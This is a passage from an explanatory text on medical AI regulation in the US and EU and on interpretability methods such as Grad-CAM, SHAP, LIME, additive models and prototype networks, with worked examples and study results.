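Congress created this exemption in 2016, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets it. The FDA issued the current version on 29 January 2026, replacing one from three weeks earlier. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria. Software that analyses medical images fails the first, so CheXNet could never qualify. The fourth is that the software is meant to let professionals "independently review the basis for such recommendations" (quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*), so that they don't rely primarily on the software when they treat a patient.

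Developers can meet much of this requirement with documents, even though it sounds like a demand for reasons. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. This information would not explain to a doctor why the software flagged a particular patient.

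The test also does not penalize opacity itself. Software that fails it must meet the FDA's rules for devices. Those rules concern safety and effectiveness, so a network that nobody can explain can still reach the market if it performs well enough in testing. London and the other defenders of testing recommend something similar, although London would ask for stronger evidence.

The 2026 revision made the exemption easier to obtain in one respect. Hardian Health reports that the FDA now more explicitly permits software that gives a single recommendation. Urgent decisions are still a problem for developers. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) says the FDA moved its concern about time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth because a doctor in a hurry may be unable to review the basis of the advice. The FDA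 didn't define "time-critical". The National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is.

### Device lists, principles and model cards

The FDA publishes a list of authorised devices that use AI. Its update of 4 September 2026 has 1,614 entries, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the same total, up from 1,451 a year earlier, and reports that none of the devices uses generative AI or a large language model. The FDA's information on this may be incomplete, since a 2025 version of its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* shows that the agency was still working out how to identify devices with language-model functions and encouraged companies to mention those functions in their public summaries.

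The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence in Software as a Medical Device* page also lists transparency principles from June 2024 for devices that learn from data. The FDA wrote these principles with the Canadian and British regulators. They define transparency as clear communication about a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic. The principles are not binding, and the phrase "when available" allows for developers being unable to explain the logic.

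A separate American rule covers the software that hospitals use for patient records. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), developers of certified record software must provide "source attributes" for any predictive tool they supply with it. These are facts about the tool, such as its inputs, how its developer checked it for fairness and whether anyone validated it on outside data. The government calls the resulting summary a model card.

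*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, from the federal office for health IT (ASTP/ONC), proposes to remove the model-card requirements, along with 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, to reduce costs for developers and providers. The office still described this as a proposal in late August 2026. According to ASTP/ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, the change would take effect with a final rule, so the proposal alone leaves the requirements in place.

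### Can a regulator look inside the network?

Annex IV of the AI Act, which lists the contents of the technical file, comes closest to requiring developers to explain a model's internals. They must describe the system's general logic, their main design choices, what they designed the system to optimise and the relevance of its different parameters. For CheXNet, a description of the 121 layers and the training penalty would probably cover most of this. A strict regulator might read "relevance of the different parameters" as a demand to explain what the network has learned. That would be an odd reading for a model with seven million parameters, and developers of a model with billions could not currently meet such a demand.

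If other ways of checking a system have failed, Annex VII lets the assessing body request access to the trained model and its parameters. The Omnibus keeps this power for medical devices. The assessing body would still have to interpret the parameters with whatever methods exist.

The Omnibus also lets the Commission's AI Office order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". This applies mainly when one company develops both a general-purpose model and the product built on it, as the large chatbot companies do. The AI Office might use this power to ask about a model's internals during an investigation, but the power doesn't create a standing duty for companies to have the answers.

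| Rule | Who receives the information | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Hospital | Documents, and an output that users can interpret |
| AI Act, Annex IV | Regulators and assessors | Documents, including the system's general logic |
| AI Act, Annex VII | Assessor, as a last resort | The trained model, without an explanation of it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected person, for Annex III uses | A reason for the decision |
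| GDPR | Person subject to certain automated decisions | A reason for the decision |
| US independent-review test | Doctor, if the software is to avoid device regulation | The basis of a recommendation, much of it through documents |
| US source attributes | Users of certified record software | Documents |

### What professional bodies ask for

The American Medical Association (AMA), a US doctors' organisation, wants more from developers than the law requires. *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* (Robeznieks, 2025) describes a policy that the AMA adopted in June 2025. Under the policy, the tools used in clinical care should normally be explainable and come with data on safety and efficacy, and exceptions should be rare and justified. A qualified person must be able to interpret the explanation and act on it. The AMA wants an independent party, such as a regulator or a medical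 society, to judge whether a tool is explainable. It does not accept explanation as a substitute for randomised trials, and it opposes letting companies use trade secrets to override a patient's right to transparency.

The policy calls for an explanation of how the device arrived at its output, but its only tests are whether a doctor can understand the explanation and use it, not whether the explanation is faithful to the model. A fluent false explanation could pass both tests. The independent judge might catch it by running experiments on the model, as DeGrave did with the lettering on the X-rays. The AMA seems aware that its terms need work. The report behind the policy describes explainability as "hard to explain", and the delegates asked for a list of definitions.

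In a later policy, the AMA calls for laws that would make health plans give doctors and patients the specific clinical logic, evidence and version history behind decisions that AI helps to make. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* describes the policy.

The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which accept several kinds of input such as text and images, is also advisory. It builds on principles from 2021 that include explainability. It recommends that governments require independent audits, with published results, after the release of models used on a large scale.

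### A sepsis alert and a chatbot

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delaying treatment makes it more dangerous. Suppose a hospital's record software scans every patient's vital signs and blood results, and alerts a doctor that one patient may have sepsis. A colleague pastes that patient's numbers into a general chatbot and asks whether it is sepsis. The chatbot says yes and adds three paragraphs of reasons.

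In the United States, the alert would probably count as a device, because the decision is urgent and the software raises the alarm unprompted. Its developer would need to show the FDA that it is safe and effective. If the alert comes with certified record software, the hospital should also receive its source attributes while that rule remains in force. In the EU, the alert is a medical device that will normally need outside assessment, so Article 13 will apply from August 2028 unless an identical version is on sale before then. The patient will have a claim under Article 86 only if the hospital uses the alert for emergency triage.

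Whether the chatbot is regulated as a medical device depends largely on what its developer says it is for. A company that sells a general assistant and doesn't present it as a diagnostic tool will usually stay outside American and European device rules, even if doctors use it for diagnosis every day. If the patient had asked the question at home, the 2026 guidance would have been little help because, as Covington notes, it covers only software for professionals.

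European law imposes some duties on the chatbot's developer. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design such systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, according to the European Commission's page *Guidelines transparency AI-generated content*. Developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. European law does not require anyone to tell the doctor how often the chatbot is right about sepsis.

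A company could adapt the chatbot for doctors and seek the American exemption. The chatbot's written reasons would help, because they appear to give doctors a basis to review. The alert gives only a score, so it would lack this advantage even if its developer had tested it far more thoroughly.

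## What do heat maps and feature scores reveal about a prediction?

A sepsis alert that gives doctors only a score can still come with reasons, because a developer can add a post-hoc explanation. The usual tools estimate how much each part of the input mattered to one prediction. For an image, the result is a heat map. For a patient's record, it is a list of feature scores, one for each input. ("Feature" is a statistician's word for an input here.)

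### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM, the method behind most of the medical heat maps discussed here. They designed it for networks that slide filters over an image, as CheXNet does. Grad-CAM starts from the activation maps near the end of the network, which in CheXNet are the 1,024 grids of 7 by 7 values.

The method first works out how much each map matters to the diagnosis. It uses gradients: the gradient of a score with respect to an activation is the rate at which the score would change if that activation rose slightly. Software gets all the gradients in one backward pass through the network. Grad-CAM averages them over the positions in map $k$ to give the map a single weight for diagnosis $c$:

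$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

Here $y^c$ is the score for the diagnosis before the network turns it into a probability, $A_{ij}^k$ is the activation at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of positions, 49 for CheXNet. Grad-CAM then multiplies each map by its weight and adds the maps up, cell by cell:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

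ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose there were only two maps, with weights 0.5 and −1. A cell where the maps have values of 3 and 1 gets a total of 0.5 and shows up faintly. A cell where they have values of 1 and 2 gets −1.5, which ReLU changes to 0. Software then stretches the small grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative totals because, in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the regions that count against "cat" probably belong to the dog. That reason is weaker for an X-ray, where a region that lowers the pneumonia score may be clear, healthy lung. A doctor might want to see that region, but the map leaves it blank.

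Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, point out that the score of a network built like CheXNet is a weighted sum of the averages of its last feature maps. The heat map's cell totals, before negative ones are set to zero, therefore add up to the score minus a constant. The heat map shows how the score is spread over the image, so it is faithful to the network's last step, but it leaves out the 120 layers before that. Those layers mix neighbouring positions many times, so a cell can depend on pixels far outside the block it covers on the screen.

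The map also can't show what the network detected in the bright region. When the area over a collapsed lung lights up, the network may have detected the chest tube rather than the collapse. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this limit with a photograph in which Grad-CAM locates the cat but doesn't make clear why the network called it a tiger cat.

The Grad-CAM paper proposed sharpening the heat map by multiplying it by a much more detailed one from an older method called Guided Backpropagation, which follows gradients back to individual pixels and discards negative values. The combined map, called Guided Grad-CAM, picks out details such as stripes and pointed ears. It looks like a much better explanation, but it later did badly in tests.

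### Sharing out a risk score

Feature scores for patient records often rely on Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. In an invented example, a model estimates the risk that a patient will need intensive care from three inputs: age, blood pressure and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The average output over all patients is 10%. For an 81-year-old with low blood pressure and high lactate, the output is 46%, so the scores for the three inputs must add up to the difference of 36 percentage points.

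The method needs to know what the model would output if some inputs were missing. Most models can't run with blanks, so software fills the gaps with values from other patients and averages the results. Suppose it gets these:

| Inputs available | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Age | 14% |
| Blood pressure | 20% |
| Lactate | 18% |
| Age and blood pressure | 26% |
| Age and lactate | 22% |
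| Blood pressure and lactate | 40% |
| All three | 46% |

How much lactate adds depends on what is already there. On its own it raises the output from 10% to 18%, but after blood pressure it raises it from 20% to 40%. The Shapley value is an input's average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could arrive:

| Order of arrival | Age | Blood pressure | Lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, blood pressure, lactate | 4 | 12 | 20 |
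| Age, lactate, blood pressure | 4 | 24 | 8 |
| Blood pressure, age, lactate | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Blood pressure, lactate, age | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Lactate, age, blood pressure | 4 | 24 | 8 |
| Lactate, blood pressure, age | 6 | 22 | 8 |
| **Average** | **5** | **17** | **14** |

The general formula does the same without listing every order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

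$N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $S$ is any group that leaves out input $i$, and $v(S)$ is the average output when only the inputs in $S$ are available. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. For lactate, the formula gives $\frac{2}{6}\cdot 8+\frac{1}{6}\cdot 8+\frac{1}{6}\cdot 20+\frac{2}{6}\cdot 20 = 14$.

The three values add up to 36, because Shapley values always account for the whole difference. But they don't show that blood pressure and lactate interact, which the doctor would probably want to know. Together, the two inputs raise the risk by 30 points, 12 more than the sum of what they add separately. The Shapley values include 6 of those 12 points for each input.

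The scores are also easy to misread. Lactate has a score of 14, but removing the lactate result would lower the output by 20 points, from 46% to 26%. The score doesn't predict what the model would output if the lactate were normal either, but somebody could find that out by entering a normal value.

### What SHAP and LIME do instead

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of the inputs, and each extra input doubles the number of subsets. Three inputs have 8 subsets and twenty have 1,048,576, which would take about 17 minutes at a thousand model runs a second. A clinical note of 1,000 tokens has $2^{1000}$ subsets, a 302-digit number and more runs than any computer could complete.

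SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of methods for approximating Shapley values. One method averages the results from a random sample of the orders in which features can be added. Each order still takes about 1,000 runs of the model for a 1,000-token note, and an average over a few dozen orders can be noisy. Another method runs the model on a sample of feature subsets and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. It gives some subsets more influence on the fit so that the coefficients approach the Shapley values.

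Some faster versions for neural networks use gradients. Chapagai and colleagues used one called expected gradients, with 50 other X-rays for comparison. The software blends the patient's X-ray with one of the others in a random proportion and computes the gradient for each pixel of the blend. It multiplies each gradient by the difference between the two original images at that pixel, then averages the results over 100 blends. This takes little enough computation to be practical for an image with 100,000 pixels, but the result can differ from the Shapley value in the formula when inputs interact strongly.

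If a risk score is a weighted sum of 30 measurements, its Shapley values can be calculated without these shortcuts. When the software replaces omitted measurements with values from other patients, the Shapley value of a measurement is its coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the average.

LIME, from 2016, scores features without using Shapley values. It makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model near that input. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, LIME divided each X-ray into patches of similar pixels and made 1,000 copies with some patches blanked out. Each patch's score was its coefficient in the weighted sum. A different random set of copies can produce different scores. *Bridging trust and performance in intelligent systems* (Arul Selvam and Tamije Selvy, 2026)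 lists this instability as a limitation of LIME on language models, and heavy computation as a limitation of SHAP.

### Patients who could not exist

SHAP and LIME both run the model on altered inputs, some of which are unrealistic. Removing "diabetes" from a record but leaving the insulin describes a patient who would rarely exist, and replacing a patient's age with someone else's can produce a pregnant 81-year-old. The model's output on such inputs can be arbitrary because it wasn't trained on anything like them, yet that output is still averaged into the explanation. Other alterations change the meaning of the input, as when deleting "no" from "no sign of pneumothorax" reverses the finding. *Beyond the Black Box* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2024) raises the same problem for tests that judge an explanation by removing inputs and measuring how the model's performance changes.

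Developers can avoid impossible patients by filling each gap only with values from patients who match on the remaining inputs, but this can give a score to an input that the model ignores. Suppose a model uses the insulin prescription and ignores the diagnosis of diabetes. Patients with diabetes are more likely to take insulin, so the average output rises once the diagnosis is available, and the diagnosis gets a positive score. A developer who is looking for shortcuts should probably accept some impossible patients, to avoid mistaking an ignored input for a shortcut.

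### Maps that survive the destruction of the network

A simple way to check a heat map is to replace the network's learned parameters with random numbers and see whether the map changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this to networks trained on ordinary images in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), starting at the output and working back to the first layer. By the end, the networks retained nothing they had learned, so a map that still looked the same couldn't have been showing what they had learned.

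Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely did. The guided maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. So the sharp stripes and ears may have come largely from the photograph.

Other methods gave results that were harder to interpret. Integrated Gradients, for example, multiplies a sum of gradients by the input, which leaves an imprint of the image on the map. After the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, the shape of a bird was still visible, so somebody judging by eye could have missed that the pattern of positive and negative values was already lost.

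In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels. The networks memorised the shuffled labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. The medical equivalent would be to train a network on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its explanations matched those of a network trained on the real diagnoses, they could not be explaining the relation between scan and diagnosis.

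Researchers disagree about how bad this is for Guided Backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put two objects into each image and trained networks to classify only one of them. Guided Backpropagation then passed, so the earlier result depended partly on the images. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified, including one version of SHAP, was sensitive to randomised parameters. Even so, passing shows only that a map depends on the network in some way, not that the map is right.

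### Heat maps against radiologists' markings

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), including Adebayo, applied the randomisation test to chest X-rays and compared the maps with marked areas of disease. They tested eight saliency methods on one dataset of collapsed lungs and one of pneumonia. They scored each map by treating the brightness of each pixel as a prediction that the pixel belongs to the diseased area, so a perfect map would score 1.

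| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of eight heat maps | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of all earlier markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat map (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

For the second row, the researchers averaged the markings from the training and validation images into a single picture and used it for every test patient. This picture contains no information about the individual patient, yet it beat seven of the eight methods for pneumonia. For collapsed lungs, Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from it.

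XRAI located disease best but failed the randomisation test in both datasets. A map can apparently highlight the right area without depending much on what the network learned. Guided Backpropagation passed this time, though Arun and colleagues used a different pass mark. After randomisation, a map had to differ from the original at least as much as the maps of two different patients usually do.

Another test compared maps of the same X-rays from two networks of the same kind, trained from different random starts. On a scale where 1 means identical, the heat-map methods scored between 0.18 and 0.64 for collapsed lungs, while the network trained to locate the disease scored 0.98. The maps aren't necessarily at fault, because the two networks may have relied on different evidence. But if a supplier retrained a model, a hospital could see the explanations change while the diagnoses stayed the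 same.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared heat maps with radiologists. Two radiologists made the reference markings for ten kinds of finding on X-rays from Stanford, and other radiologists marked the same images independently. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap with the reference markings was about a quarter lower than the other radiologists'. The gap was 29% on hit rate, a more lenient measure under which a map succeeds if its brightest point falls inside the marked area.

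The results behind the averages vary widely by condition. Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference markings better than the radiologists did for collapsed air spaces and consolidation. It did worst on lung lesions, and *SHAMSUL* (2023), which used the same markings, reports that all four of its methods also failed on lung lesions.

The result for "support devices", a category that includes tubes, is relevant to the chest-tube problem in CheXNet. The network recognised these devices almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the heat map fell on the device only 36% of the time. Grad-CAM did worst with small and elongated shapes, such as tubes. A heat map that misses a tube is therefore poor evidence that the network did not use it.

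Saporta and colleagues suspect that the maps miss disease because their grid is too coarse, since 14 by 14 cells stretched over an X-ray of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels can't follow a thin outline. When a map misses the disease, the network may have used a shortcut that the map correctly shows, or the network may have used the right area and the map is wrong. Comparing the map with radiologists' judgments can't distinguish these cases, because it measures whether the map is plausible, not whether it faithfully shows what the network used.

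### A transformer at a new hospital

The networks in these tests all slide filters over the image. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and processes them as tokens. Chapagai and colleagues trained a vision transformer and a DenseNet-121 on X-rays from the NIH, then tested both on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

On 520 findings from Stanford, the radiologists had a hit rate of 0.888, Grad-CAM on the DenseNet 0.575 and Grad-CAM on the transformer 0.381. The transformer diagnosed almost as well as the DenseNet, so poor diagnosis can't explain much of the gap. Grad-CAM may simply suit transformers badly. On the transformer, SHAP and LIME agreed moderately with each other about how far the evidence lay inside the chest, and Grad-CAM agreed with neither. (The hit rates at the NIH were lower still, but the reference there is weaker. *Rethinking weakly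 supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) notes that a single radiologist drew each box after seeing the label.)

The study mainly tested whether doctors could use a map to tell that a diagnosis is wrong. This would have been useful, because 47% to 66% of the findings the networks reported were false alarms, depending on the network and the hospital. The researchers measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, expecting false alarms to come with maps that highlighted areas outside it, but mostly they didn't. Adding this measure to an error detector based on the network's confidence never raised the detector's AUC by more than 0.011.

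In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet's reported findings were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence lowered that to 42.1%, compared with 50.3% for the half with the most concentrated heat maps.

The measure is crude, since a map that highlights the wrong lung scores just as well as one that highlights the correct one. A radiologist might notice the difference, but none took part in this test. Still, the study rules out an automatic check on whether the network "looked at the chest".

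Maps from scans with many slices can be much worse. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a conventional 3D network. Only 37 highlighted the right slice, and none pointed to the core of the lesion. The paper presents maps of its own transformer's attention weights as a better alternative. But as Arul Selvam and Tamije Selvy note, attention weights don't always reflect what caused the output, so even a better-placed attention map needs testing.

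### Why they say less about larger models

Cedro and Chlebus tested most directly whether a network's size affects the quality of its explanations. They trained four networks of the same family, with 6 to 43 million parameters, to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, and compared three gradient-based explanations with marked areas of the lungs. In 11 of 12 statistical tests, the quality of the explanations did not differ significantly between the networks. The test set had only about 440 images, so the tests could have missed small differences. The result also may not hold for much larger models, since the largest network has about a hundredth of the parameters of the smaller MedGemma.

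People can also run these methods on much larger models. Computing a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass whatever the model's size, but it requires access to the parameters. LIME and the versions of SHAP that only alter inputs can work even on a model behind a company's interface, as long as it returns probabilities. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that the score in Grad-CAM's formula can be for a word in a caption as well as a diagnosis.

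A free-text answer has no single score to explain. A model that writes 200 tokens about a 1,000-token note makes 200 predictions, and scoring every token of the note for each prediction gives 200,000 numbers. Many would be accurate but useless. For example, once a model has written "consolidation in the right lower", the next word is almost certain to be "lobe", and the scores would correctly be highest for the words just before it. A developer can avoid this by asking the model a yes-or-no question and explaining only the answer, but answering that question is a different task from writing the report.

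Long notes are also repetitive. If a note mentions diabetes in five places, deleting one mention may not change the prediction, so a method that deletes one word at a time would score all five as unimportant. Shapley values would split the credit five ways, so the most important fact in the note could rank below a word that appears only once.

The number of possible interactions also grows with the number of inputs. The risk model's three inputs form three pairs, while 1,000 tokens form 499,500. Any of those pairs could interact as blood pressure and lactate do, and one score per token can't show which ones do. Scoring whole sentences takes less computation and keeps "no sign of pneumothorax" together, but the doctor learns only which sentence mattered.

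A model that handles both images and text can be asked directly where the disease is. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) does this with the Stanford X-rays and scores the answers by the same hit rate. This is a fair test of whether such a model can find a lesion. But asking for the location is a separate question from asking for the diagnosis, and the model could get the location right after basing its diagnosis on something else in the image.

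## Can a medical model be built so that people can follow it?

Developers can give a model a structure that people can read directly, instead of explaining the model afterwards. This works for patient records with little or no loss of accuracy, but it is harder to do with images and free text.

### Adding up curves

A weighted sum like the 30-measurement risk score is easy to follow but crude. Age gets a single coefficient, so a year adds as much risk at 30 as at 80. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each coefficient with a curve:

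$$g(\mathrm{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

If $y$ is 1 for patients who die and 0 for the others, $\mathrm{E}[y]$ is the probability of death. The curve $f_j$ converts the patient's value on input $j$ into points, and $\beta_0$ is the baseline. The function $g$ puts the probability on a scale where points can be added. Software converts the total back to a probability with the same formula as CheXNet's last step.

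*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used this kind of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The baseline score is about −2.2, or a 10% risk. Being 86 adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. For a patient with both, if nothing else changes the score, the total is at least −0.85, or a risk of about 30%. A doctor with a printout of the curves could check this by hand.

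A plain GAM can't represent an interaction, such as the one between blood pressure and lactate in the intensive-care example. Caruana and colleagues therefore add terms for pairs of inputs:

$$g(\mathrm{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

People can view each pair of inputs as a coloured grid. The pneumonia data had 46 inputs, which make 1,035 possible pairs, and the model includes ten of them. The whole model is therefore 56 graphs, one for each input and one for each included pair.

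### The asthma rule

The pneumonia data came from a project in the mid-1990s that aimed to treat low-risk patients at home and admit the others. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another program, which learned readable rules, produced the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die of pneumonia.

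The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that when the researchers asked them about the rule, they said it was probably a true pattern in the data. Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that they tended to seek help sooner. A program that used the rule to send them home would have taken away the care that made their risk look low.

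An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have exposed this problem. The test patients with asthma had also received intensive care, so a model scored better if it predicted a low risk for them. A test at another hospital would probably have given the same result if that hospital also treated asthma patients aggressively.

The researchers were sure that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care, and a network would then recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could fix it by changing one number.

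Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to the records of 14,199 patients from the project, and the asthma graph again wrongly showed asthma lowering the risk. Someone editing the model can delete that graph, so that asthma has no effect, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting a graph does not change the baseline, because every graph averages zero over the training patients.

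In other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason. Nobody had noticed this in the 1990s. The heart-rate graph had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of 0. No patient had a rate between 40 and 120, so apparently somebody had entered every normal heart rate as 0.

Editing doesn't fully solve the problem, though. Wheezing is another of the 46 inputs, and its graph could still include part of the asthma effect after the asthma graph is removed. An editor who redraws the asthma graph instead has to use medical judgment to decide how much risk asthma should add, because the data include few asthma patients who went without aggressive care.

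Additive models also become harder to read as they grow. Caruana and colleagues built a second one, with 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They sorted the terms by how much each contributed to a given patient's risk, rather than going through them all. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top four terms were all counts of earlier hospital stays. Usually fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient, so a doctor can follow the prediction, but a misleading rule like the asthma one could go unnoticed among the more than 4,000 other terms.

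### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should use models like these instead of explaining opaque ones. She has two main reasons.

The first is that a separate explanation has to be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, a doctor can't tell whether her patient is in the other 10%. Even an explanation that matched every output could misdescribe the model, because it might use different inputs. Rudin's example is a program that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data she has studied, so an explanation that refers to race could reproduce the predictions of a program that never used race.

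This argument is strongest against methods that imitate the model, such as LIME. Grad-CAM doesn't imitate the model, and it is exact about the last step of CheXNet. Rudin objects that heat maps leave out too much. She shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

Rudin's second reason is that high-stakes decisions rarely need an opaque model. When the inputs are meaningful measurements, she finds that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well. She suggests this is because many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well. If this group of models, called the "Rashomon set", is large and varied, it probably includes one that people can read. She presents this as a theory and admits that finding the readable model can take difficult computation and a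 lot of expert time.

She also proposes two rules. The stricter one would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. The weaker one would make sellers report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A hospital buying a sepsis alert could ask for that figure even if no law requires it.

An additive model is hard to follow when its inputs come from raw images or free text, because a single pixel or word doesn't have a fixed meaning. An additive model of CheXNet's input would have a curve for each of 150,528 numbers, and the curve for one pixel would be useless because the pixel shows a rib in one patient and lung in the next. A word means something by itself, but a "no" earlier in the sentence can reverse it.

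Rudin accepts much of this for images. She writes that interpretability has no clear definition in computer vision, and that it would make no sense to aim for using fewer pixels. Grote distinguishes a strong version of interpretability by design, in which the whole model is simple, from a moderate one that combines a neural network with readable parts. He thinks the strong version may not be feasible in medicine and the moderate one is more promising.

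### Findings first, then the diagnosis

One moderate design is the concept bottleneck. A neural network predicts a list of named findings from the image, and a second, usually simpler, model predicts the diagnosis from that list alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tried this on 36,369 data points from a study of knee arthritis. The network predicted findings such as bone spurs, and the second model used them to grade the severity of the disease. The paper reports accuracy competitive with ordinary networks.

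If the list includes "bone spurs" and the doctor sees none, she can correct the entry and have the software recompute the grade. A heat map can't be corrected this way. However, people have to label the findings in the training images, and the diagnosis can only use findings they thought to name.

In practice, the scores for the named findings can leak extra information, because they are usually decimal numbers. Suppose the network gives bone spurs a score of 0.90 in X-rays from one hospital and 0.93 in X-rays from another. To a doctor, both scores mean that there are bone spurs. But if the second hospital has sicker patients, the model that assigns the grade can use the difference to grade more accurately. The grade then depends partly on the hospital, even though the screen shows only "bone spurs".

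Leakage is most likely when developers train both parts together, because training then rewards any score that improves the final grade. If they first train the part that scores the findings and then freeze it, they remove that reward, although the scores may still carry extra information by accident. Rounding every finding to yes or no prevents most leakage but also discards legitimate information about how certain or severe a finding is.

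A developer could check for leakage by taking patients with identical findings and swapping their scores. If the grades get much worse, the decimals contained something that the names don't mention. (It might be severity rather than the hospital, so the developer would still have to find out which.)

### A network that compares mammograms

A prototype network explains its output by pointing to earlier cases. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021), which Rudin co-wrote, presents one for breast masses. The network classifies the edge, or margin, of a mass as circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct (fuzzy) or spiculated (spiked, a sign of cancer).

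The first part is a standard image network, VGG-16. It turns the picture into a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each with a list of 512 numbers. The model also stores 11 prototypes. Each prototype is a list copied from one cell of a training image, so software can display the piece of mammogram it came from. To compare a cell with a prototype, the model computes the squared distance $d$ between the two lists and converts it into a similarity:

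$$s = \log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A close match gets a high similarity, and a distant one gets a similarity near zero. For each prototype, the model averages the similarities of the nine best-matching cells. It then uses weighted sums of these averages to compute one score per margin type. The radiologist sees which parts of the mass resemble which earlier cases.

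The probability of cancer depends only on the three margin scores:

$$y^{\text{mal}} = -16\,y^{\text{circumscribed}} - 10\,y^{\text{indistinct}} + 6\,y^{\text{spiculated}}$$

A final function turns $y^{\text{mal}}$ into a probability. Barnett and colleagues fitted this equation after training the margin classifier, so the cancer labels could not influence the margin scores. This gives the protection against leakage described above but leaves the same gap, because the equation uses raw scores instead of a simple choice of margin type.

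Their first attempt, with an existing prototype design, was accurate but relied on parts of the image that had nothing to do with the margin. A radiologist then marked the relevant areas on 30 images, and the training procedure penalised prototypes for matching anywhere else. In the final model, 94% of the best-matching area lay inside the lesion, compared with 45% for Grad-CAM on an ordinary VGG-16. By a stricter measure, which counts only the part of the margin that the radiologist would mark, the figures were 41% and 21%. A readable design can still learn shortcuts, but here it helped the developers see them.

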